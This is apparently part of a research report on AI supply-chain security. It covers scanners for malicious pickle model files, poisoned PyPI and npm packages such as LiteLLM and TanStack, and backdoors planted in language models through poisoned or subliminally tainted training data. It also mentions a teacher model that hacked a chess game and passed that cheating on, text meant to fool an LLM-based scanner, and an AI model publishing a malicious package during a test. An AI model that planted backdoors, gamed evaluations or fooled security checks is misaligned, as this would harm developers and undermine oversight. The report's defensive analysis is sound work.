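Results varied widely between libraries. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from one popular text library but only 15 of 51 recent YOLO models. The failures often occurred because the files referred to the same function by inconsistent names. The researchers also had to edit the code of five libraries by hand before their analysis would work. Ohayon and colleagues point out that if an attacker has tampered with a library's code, PickleBall will also allow the attacker's functions.

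### Judging the whole file

Ohayon and colleagues built a statistical detector, SafePickle, that measures how often each kind of instruction occurs in a file and ignores function names. It learns from labelled examples which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious files. The team collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained the detector on some and tested it on the rest.

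The SafePickle paper reports an F1 score of 90%. F1 normally combines the share of malicious files that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But the paper's detection rates correspond to 14 of 16 malicious test files caught and four false alarms among 130 harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 82%. The 90% figure appears to average this score with a second one for recognizing harmless files, which the paper leaves out when it scores rival scanners. SafePickle still beats those scanners on this test, but by less than the reported scores suggest.

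SafePickle did worse on PickleBall's collection, where it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. Picklescan caught 97% of the malicious files in that collection and flagged only about 7% of the harmless ones, but it had flagged every harmless file in SafePickle's own collection. An accuracy figure for one of these tools is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which files the testers chose.

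DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, tries to work out what a file would do with each function. It lets the real framework open the file, so it finds the pickle data the same way ordinary loading does. Just before Python would carry out the instructions, DITTO intercepts them. It simulates the routine ones and replaces any import or call that could be dangerous with a placeholder that records what would have happened. It then discards the records that are irrelevant to security, which in one malicious file reduced 258 recorded steps to two. A large language model judges whether the remaining records look like steps to rebuild a model or like an attack.

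The test set contained 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO caught all 92 and raised an average of seven false alarms per run. It took about four seconds per file, almost all of it spent running the language model.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With a small OpenAI model it missed 24 malicious files, and with a small Google model it made no mistakes. The default model, from DeepSeek, raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, its reasoning described the file as harmless but its final verdict was malicious. An attacker might also put text in a file to convince the language model that the file is harmless. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but that is far too little evidence that DITTO would resist a determined attacker.

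The table shows how often each tool made each kind of error, counting only the files that the tool could process. ModelScan could process 79% of all files.

| Tool | Who tested it, and on what | Malicious files missed | Harmless files stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Qin and colleagues, 1,051 files | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues, same files | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling, default list | Qin and colleagues, same files | 1.2% | 99.5% |
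| PyTorch weights-only mode | Kellas and colleagues, 336 files | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues, same files | 0% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle | Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall's collection | 7.0% | 39.2% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues, 1,051 files | 0% | 0.7% |

Trail of Bits, which developed Fickling, reports that the tool caught every malicious file in the company's own test and passed 99% of the clean ones. These results probably differ from those in the table because the tests used different approved lists. Trail of Bits built its list from 3,000 popular model files, while the default list that Qin and colleagues tested allows little beyond a few basic Python types.

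The zeros in the table offer limited reassurance because the tests measure only how well a tool handles attacks that somebody has already discovered. Of PickleBall's 84 malicious files, 82 came from earlier studies that had found them with scanners, and the researchers made the other two. The sample therefore could not have included an attack that had escaped every scanner on Hugging Face. DITTO's test set reused many of the same files and added some known methods of evasion.

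### Ten malicious files among 100,000

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when malicious files are rare. In an invented example, a site receives 100,000 model files, of which 10 are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

| | Files | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,009 |

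Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, one reviewer will need about six working weeks to check them all, and one malicious file will still have got through. After a hundred false alarms in a row, the reviewer may well start dismissing them at a glance.

In general, if a fraction *b* of files are malicious, and the scanner catches a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

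*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the scanner could flag only about one harmless file in 11,000. No test described here is big enough to establish such a low rate. With the Google model, DITTO raised no false alarms on 959 harmless files, but a tool that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless files would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. A 0.3% rate would give the site 300 false alarms.

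A frontier developer can handle false alarms more easily than a public site because it has fewer files to check. If its staff request 300 outside model files in a month, a 1% false-alarm rate means about three wasted investigations, which one engineer can handle. Even Picklescan's 28.7% rate would mean only 86. But the developer is also a more attractive target, and a capable attacker would test a file against the public scanners before sending it, so the 90% detection rate is the least reliable of these figures for a developer.

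### The imitation of an OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the security company's researchers found a copy on Hugging Face on 7 May, under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to the genuine documentation. Unlike the original, it told users to download the repository and run a script.

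The malicious code was in a Python script called loader.py. The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored there, the attacker could change it without touching the repository. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without a visible error.

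The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number, so it is not a count of victims. All but ten of the repository's 667 likes came from accounts whose names fit one of two auto-generated patterns. A reviewer who took popularity as a sign of safety would have been misled.

Neither the pickle tools nor storing the weights in safetensors would have helped, because loader.py was ordinary Python that users ran themselves. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script, five of them with GGUF in their names. Like safetensors, GGUF holds data and no executable instructions, so a user who checked only the advertised format could reasonably have thought the repository was safe.

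Yet this attack was easier to catch than a cleverly built pickle file. A provenance check would have shown that the account did not belong to OpenAI, and a signature from OpenAI would have let users check this automatically. An engineer who opened the script would have found a function presented as an integrity check that switched off a security check and ran a command from the internet. Windows malware like this would probably have failed on a training cluster, since these usually run Linux, but it could have stolen a researcher's cluster passwords if she tried the model on a Windows laptop.

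### What a change of format solves

If a developer accepts weights only in safetensors and keeps its loader up to date, it no longer has to judge whether a weights file contains malicious instructions. A program can check the format in moments, so staff under time pressure would gain almost nothing by skipping the check. Anyone who wants to load a pickle file has to ask for an exception, which leaves a record.

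The burden falls on people who need models that exist only in pickle. Often the maker can convert the file, as the nonprofit did with its monitor. If the maker has disappeared, an engineer can load the file on a sealed machine, save the weights as safetensors and bring only the new file across. Restricted loaders and scanners are still useful for files that nobody can convert, and DITTO's record of what a file would do should help an engineer decide faster.

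Converting the weights to another format doesn't change anything that comes with them. A script such as loader.py, the custom code that an unusual model needs, and any package it installs can still run commands. Conversion also leaves intact any backdoor in the weights themselves.

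## Can poisoned open-source packages be stopped before they are installed?

Suppose the nonprofit's monitor reaches AI models through LiteLLM, a popular open-source library that lets programs call many AI providers through one interface. The monitor's list of dependencies doesn't specify a version of LiteLLM, so the installer fetches the newest. The reviewers read and approve the version that is current at the time. An engineer who installs the monitor on another machine a month later may get LiteLLM code that the reviewers haven't seen.

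The installer gets that code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), Python's main public registry. JavaScript has a similar registry called npm, and almost anyone can publish on either. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects every day and relies on outside researchers to help scan for malware.

### How a trusted package turns malicious

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, which may have names similar to those of well-known packages. A reviewer can avoid many of these by checking who published a package and how long it has existed. Those checks don't help when an attacker adds malware to a package that people already trust.

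An attacker can poison an open-source package by stealing a maintainer's publishing credential. Maintainers have traditionally uploaded releases with an API token, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it until someone revokes it, so a thief can use it weeks after stealing it.

The attacker can also break into the build system, the automated service that tests, packages and uploads a project's code. Many projects use GitHub Actions, run by the code-hosting site GitHub. Malicious code that runs during a build can change the package or copy any credentials the build uses. In an earlier attack on Ultralytics, which makes YOLO models, PyPI found that the attacker had compromised the project's GitHub Actions workflows and then its publishing token.

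Installers then spread the bad version. A package states which versions of each dependency it will accept. If it accepts "1.80 or later" rather than only 1.80.0, the installer normally picks the latest release. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions that attackers published in March 2026.

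One attack can also lead to another, because the credentials that malware steals from a developer's machine may include publishing tokens that let the attackers poison other packages.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that software projects run during their builds to look for known flaws. In late February, according to Akamai, attackers stole an access token from Trivy through a badly configured GitHub workflow. Aqua disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. It later said the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones.

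Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes a series of attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group. The group put malicious code into Trivy on 19 March and into tools from another security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March.

LiteLLM's build used Trivy, a security scanner. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the build did not specify a version of Trivy, and that the malicious Trivy code copied LiteLLM's PyPI token and sent it to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms only that the company believes the compromise came from Trivy. If so, LiteLLM lost control of its package through a tool it used to check for security flaws. Scanners are also outside artifacts, and they often run where they can access credentials.

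On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program used LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package could be enough to trigger the malware.

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the AI company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after installing LiteLLM unintentionally. According to FutureSearch, his code editor started a tool that depended on the library six minutes after the second upload, and the installer fetched the new version. A bug made the malware launch copies of itself until his laptop froze. He investigated with an AI coding assistant and reported his findings.

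Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions stayed up. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes. FutureSearch reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. Those figures imply roughly 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, so most of the difference in download totals comes from the length of the window rather than how downloads were counted. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded it before 16:00 UTC that day to check for the malware, which is sensible given the uncertainty about the window.

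Users who had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had fixed the exact version to install, were unaffected because their installers did not fetch the poisoned versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected for the same reason. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time were unpinned.

The damage went beyond LiteLLM, and a breach followed at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. The security company Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

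### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM introduced a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates, but in October an attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline to publish malware.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and recorded that the exposed keys had to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code.

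Normally, an authorized engineer had to start a LiteLLM release, and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this safeguard to ship releases and bug fixes more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

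Jensen and Wang point out that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have switched it off with the owner's token. They say the attacker probably used the engineers' tokens to attract less notice. The relaxed rule made the attack quieter and perhaps quicker, but the supplier did more harm by forgetting to revoke the key. A customer who reviewed the LiteLLM code in September could not have known about that lapse.

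The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October, and the Docker images were available until 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, which is close to FutureSearch's figure for March. Neither number is a count of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times.

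Both attacks targeted credentials. In October, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within hours to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz linked this to a crime in which people run AI services on someone else's account at the owner's expense. But the October malware also had a component that could download and run more code, which an attacker could have used to sabotage an infected training system.

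### TanStack and the two OpenAI laptops

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of its packages in six minutes on 11 May 2026. The attack was part of a larger campaign that also poisoned the PyPI package of Mistral, a French AI developer.

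The malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. The company reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it saw unauthorized access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could use, and that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or production systems, stolen intellectual property or altered its software. But the repositories contained the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and asked all Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

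OpenAI was already introducing protections against this kind of attack. After an incident involving Axios, another JavaScript library, it had sped up work on a setting called minimumReleaseAge, which stops the installer from using any version younger than a chosen age, and on software to check the provenance of new packages. The rollout was phased, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

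OpenAI had chosen a suitable protection but had not yet applied it to every device, and the attackers compromised two that lacked it. This was not a waiver, because OpenAI does not describe anyone deciding to exempt those devices. The incident also does not show that staff skipped a check under pressure.

The provenance software might not have helped, because the malicious packages had valid provenance. TanStack used trusted publishing, a system that PyPI also offers. It replaces the long-lived token with a short-lived pass, which the build system obtains by proving which project and which workflow it is running. The attack went roughly like this:

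1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the project, as outsiders often do.
2. GitHub ran an automatic workflow on the proposal with too many privileges. The attacker used it to plant files in a cache, where builds store material for reuse.
3. TanStack's genuine release workflow later loaded those files.
4. The attacker's code, now running inside the release workflow, took the short-lived pass from memory and uploaded the malicious versions to npm.

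TanStack's account, which traeai's *Postmortem* summarizes, confirms that the attackers extracted the pass this way and stole no npm tokens. The security company Strobes explains that the packages then passed provenance checks because the signed record accurately named the real project and release workflow, but did not show that somebody else's code had taken over the workflow. The software company Appwrite notes that any code running in a job with permission to request the pass can publish.

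The one clue was that new versions appeared on npm even though TanStack's tests had failed, causing the workflow to skip its own publishing step. An investigator who compared the workflow run with the npm releases could have seen that something was wrong, but an ordinary provenance check does not make that comparison.

### Pinning and internal mirrors

Pinning takes little effort and would have protected most people during all three attacks, unless they updated while an attack was under way. It works best with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies. The file should also record each package's checksum, so that the installer will reject a substitute with the same version number.

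A version label does not guarantee which code is downloaded. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it moved existing version labels on GitHub to malicious code, so LiteLLM's build could have received the malware even if it had asked for a specific version by its label. PyPI therefore advises projects to identify such tools by a hash, which is computed from their contents. Docker users had a similar problem in October, when the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the bad image.

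FutureSearch adds that a lock file protects only the application it belongs to. If the nonprofit uses one while developing its monitor but publishes the monitor with the requirement "LiteLLM 1.0 or later", the developer that installs it still gets the newest version of LiteLLM, so the developer has to make its own lock file. It also has to replace the pinned versions eventually, and pinning doesn't help it decide which new version is safe.

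An internal mirror is a company's own store of packages. If the company's machines can install packages only from the mirror, the company can apply its rules in one place. OpenAI's two devices would not have needed the new settings if they could have reached npm only through a mirror that enforced a minimum age for packages. A training cluster with no internet connection needs something like a mirror anyway.

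But some mirrors fetch whatever a user requests, so they would pass on a malicious release within minutes of publication. They may also keep serving a stored copy after the public registry has deleted the original. A mirror that holds only approved versions avoids this, but someone has to spend time approving each new version an engineer needs.

A company can also depend on fewer packages. LiteLLM was not affected by the poisoned Mistral package because its code had always called Mistral's service directly instead of using the package. AI systems may make it easier for companies to write such code themselves.

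### What provenance checks would have caught

Provenance checks would have worked best against the March attack on LiteLLM. The attackers uploaded two poisoned versions directly to PyPI, and neither had a matching release on GitHub. A program that compared releases on the two sites would have found the discrepancy at once.

FutureSearch goes further and says trusted publishing would have prevented the attack, which is probably too strong. The malicious scanner ran inside LiteLLM's build, and the TanStack attackers showed seven weeks later how hostile code inside a build can obtain a publishing pass. Trusted publishing would have stopped the scanner only if LiteLLM had run it in a separate job without permission to publish.

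By October, a signature from LiteLLM was no protection, because the company's own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware, according to LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"*. The Docker image's build record did reveal the attack, because it named the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real project, BerriAI/litellm. A tired reviewer might well have missed the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have rejected the image.

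So a developer gets some added protection by checking exactly which project and workflow produced a package, as well as whether its signature is valid. But even this stricter check fails against an attack like the one on TanStack.

### A seven-day wait

A minimum age rule makes the installer ignore recent releases, without judging the packages themselves, to give other people time to find any malware first. If researchers take *t* days to expose a malicious version and the rule requires a wait of *a* days, the rule works when *t* is less than *a*. Otherwise, it shortens the exposure by *a* days.

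The other case to test is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer and then published two releases containing it, version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March.

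The table also includes Telnyx, another PyPI package that TeamPCP poisoned in March 2026.

| Malicious release | Time before removal or discovery | Effect of a seven-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 46 minutes (FutureSearch) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | Blocks it |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Blocks it |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Discovery after 20 minutes | Blocks it |
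| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Blocks the PyPI release |
| xz 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | Lets it in for the last 27 days |
| xz 5.6.1, 2024 | 20 days | Lets it in for the last 13 days |

The TanStack figure comes from Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*. Reinhardt credits an outside researcher with the discovery. The October result applies only to PyPI because an age setting in a Python installer has no effect on Docker images.

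Even a 30-day rule would have let in xz 5.6.0 on 25 March, four days before Freund's announcement. A much longer wait did protect many people, because the stable editions of the main Linux distributions adopt new software slowly and had not yet taken either version. Few AI developers would be willing to run all their software that far behind.

Provenance would not have helped much with xz either, since a genuine maintainer published the releases. Comparing the release archive with the public source code could have revealed a build script that existed only in the archive. But release archives often contain extra files for innocent reasons, so a reviewer would still have had to work out what the script did.

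The rule also depends on somebody else installing new releases early. If everyone had waited a week in March, McMahon's laptop would not have frozen and the malware might have lasted longer. Security companies examine new packages whether or not anyone else installs them, and PyPI can automatically quarantine packages based on reports from trusted researchers. Automatic defences also limited the harm when one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI during a test, an incident disclosed in the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

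Attackers can adapt too. The bug that froze McMahon's laptop was a mistake that a more careful author would have avoided. The October malware regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of further code, and the file was empty when the security company Socket looked. An attacker who expects a seven-day rule could publish a version that does nothing suspicious for eight days. Researchers might still find the hidden code by reading it, but fewer symptoms would alert them. The quick discoveries in the table are therefore an optimistic guide to how well the rule would work once many companies used it.

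### When the new version is the fix

A minimum age for packages delays urgent security fixes too. When a project fixes a serious flaw, it usually publishes the repaired code, and attackers can study the change to learn how to exploit older versions. A strict seven-day rule, for example, would have left the training cluster exposed for a week after PyTorch fixed the flaw that let a file run commands in weights-only mode.

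PyPI recommends pairing the rule with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, so that important security fixes can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating dependencies, already make this exception by default. An engineer can also override the rule for a single installation. The exception for security fixes should require a public notice of the flaw from a source other than the release itself. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen token could get a malicious version past the wait by describing it as an urgent fix.

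Waiting to install new releases may do very little to prevent ordinary bugs. In July 2026, two LiteLLM releases broke a feature that saves money on repeated requests to Claude, and some customers' daily spending doubled or tripled until a fix came out on 10 July. A company that always took the newest version at least seven days old would have hit the same bug about a week later and received the fix on 17 July. The rule works better against malware because the registry removes malicious versions but usually leaves faulty ones in place.

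Teams can also delay updates for longer than a seven-day rule requires. After the March attack, FutureSearch got into the habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later had a billing problem because it had deployed an older version, even though the fix had been available for three weeks, long enough for a seven-day rule to allow it.

A waiting period is one of the easier checks to keep during a takeoff because, unlike a review, it takes up nobody's time, and engineers can usually keep working with the old version. Developers in a hurry would still want a shorter wait, and the table suggests that one could be enough. A one-day rule would have blocked the same releases as a seven-day rule, and neither would have stopped xz. However, a one-day rule could let through an attack that researchers take two or three days to notice.

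## Can a review find hidden behaviour in outside datasets and model weights?

Malware in a package has to run to cause harm, and people sometimes notice its effects, as McMahon did when his laptop froze. A poisoned dataset has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the training text better. If a few hundred documents contain an odd phrase followed by a certain kind of text, the model may learn to produce that kind of text after the phrase. The training program runs as intended, so there are no hostile instructions for a malware scanner to find.

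A backdoor in finished weights is just as inert until its trigger appears.

### Pages that change after someone lists them

Some of the largest web datasets are lists of addresses, and each developer downloads the contents itself. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two attacks on web datasets. In a split-view attack, the attacker buys an expired domain from the list and puts new content at the old address, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but the snapshot keeps it.

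Checksums work well against the split-view attack. If the dataset's maker records a checksum for each page when listing it, a downloader can reject any page that has changed since. This also discards pages that changed for innocent reasons, but a developer with plenty of data can do without them. Checksums don't help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when its checksum is computed. A better defence is to include only edits that have survived for some days, similar to requiring a minimum age for packages.

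Neither defence helps if a page was malicious from the start and nobody objected to it. An attacker can publish such a page on an ordinary website and wait for someone to collect it.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

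The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each was an extract from an ordinary document, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

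Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models ended training with rises of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They also cite an earlier estimate that attackers could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset, which is more than a thousand times as large a share.

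In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a frontier model. The largest model in the study was small by frontier standards, and the behaviours were simple. A backdoor that made an agent act maliciously only in certain situations might need more examples. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

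Even so, the small number is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to check a dataset by reading part of it. In an invented example, a developer has 500 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a reviewer reads a random sample of 10,000. The average number of poisoned documents in such a sample is

10,000 × 250 / 500,000,000 = 0.005.

The reviewer has about a 1-in-200 chance of seeing a poisoned document. To have an even chance, she would have to read about 1.4 million documents, which would take roughly two years of full-time work at ten seconds each. She would also have to recognize the poisoned document.

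A program can read all 500 million documents, and it would probably find the gibberish ones easily. It could also wrongly flag many clean documents without doing much harm. If it flagged one in a thousand, the developer could delete all 500,000 without looking at them and lose only 0.1% of its data. But with model files and packages, someone has to investigate each false alarm. Automatic filtering is therefore worth doing for any poison a program can recognize. Datasets in which every example looks normal are harder to check.

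### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers take a model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
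3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the number sequences, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the owl much more often than before.

A reviewer who read every line of that dataset would see only numbers. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish ordinary numbers from those generated by a teacher model that favoured a particular animal, and it did barely better than guessing. They confirmed the main effect, which was large in some cases. One student based on Qwen, a Chinese open model, named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But a model from the French developer Mistral showed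 almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured.

In the original experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why this could matter. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. For any prompt, let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about *Jd*. A student that starts as the base model, and takes one small training step to reduce that difference, moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and *d* is

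*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the step never takes the student away from the teacher. A model that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Real training involves many steps on sampled text, and the calculation does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass.

Later experiments suggest that the shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the teacher's animal more readily than every student in the comparison group, and the typical increase in probability among them was 35 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, only 14% of students did, and the typical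 increase was 2.5 points. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning would occur in ordinary large-scale training. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reported that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the first claim. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model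 that preferred cats, their fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, while the student with the smallest LoRA add-on named it 87% of the time. But a fully trained student did pick up the preference when they supplied far more data. Frontier developers have far more data, so they shouldn't rely on full training as a defence.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model can pass on more worrying traits than a love of owls. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. Another teacher cheated at a chess game that a player could win only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the board. Its students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for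 the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which an ordinary text dataset would not include. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that complex traits can pass this way than that a dataset seller could easily arrange it.

### When an outside model writes the training data

A developer that trains on text from a rival's model gets some protection against hidden behaviour because the two base models differ. It gets less if it fine-tunes an open model on text from somebody else's version of the same model, as a team building a small classifier might. The protection may also disappear when a data vendor uses the developer's own model. Suppose a vendor sells the developer 50,000 worked examples that its staff produced by prompting the developer's public chatbot. A dishonest employee could add a secret instruction to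 every prompt. If the developer then fine-tunes the chatbot's base model on those examples, the model being trained has the same base as the model that wrote them.

Frontier developers seldom disclose who or what wrote their training data, so it is hard to establish how often they train on text from somebody else's model. Tang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma family as an example of a common practice, training small models on the next-token probabilities of a larger one, but this is not evidence that the larger model came from outside Google. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. A reviewer should therefore ask a vendor which model wrote the examples and what instructions it was given, though the reviewer may be unable to check the answer.

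Training a different base model from the one that generated the data offers little protection when the data are ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 to feel warmly towards a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 everyday requests concisely. They removed every answer that matched any of roughly 100 search patterns for the target, then had another model check three times for hidden sympathy. The remaining data looked like training data for short answers. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the Reagan dataset, with a random tenth removed, it named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

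The team then tried eleven defences that work on the data. In one, a model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked removed anything suspicious. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the examples, and GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time. A filter for unusual word frequencies caught about 5%, not much more than it flagged in clean data. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a conventional backdoor that inserted the odd word "BadMagick". The low rates against the new attack are partly due to the test's design, because the attackers had already removed whatever a similar filter could find, but a real attacker could do that too.

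Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, and this worked better than the marginal benefit they describe. The benefit was modest for GPT-4.1, where the Reagan figure fell to 60%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the Reagan figure fell from 78% to 24%, and the figures for two of the other three targets also fell by more than half, but the United Kingdom figure rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing seems to destroy some of the signal, but it is at best an unreliable defence.

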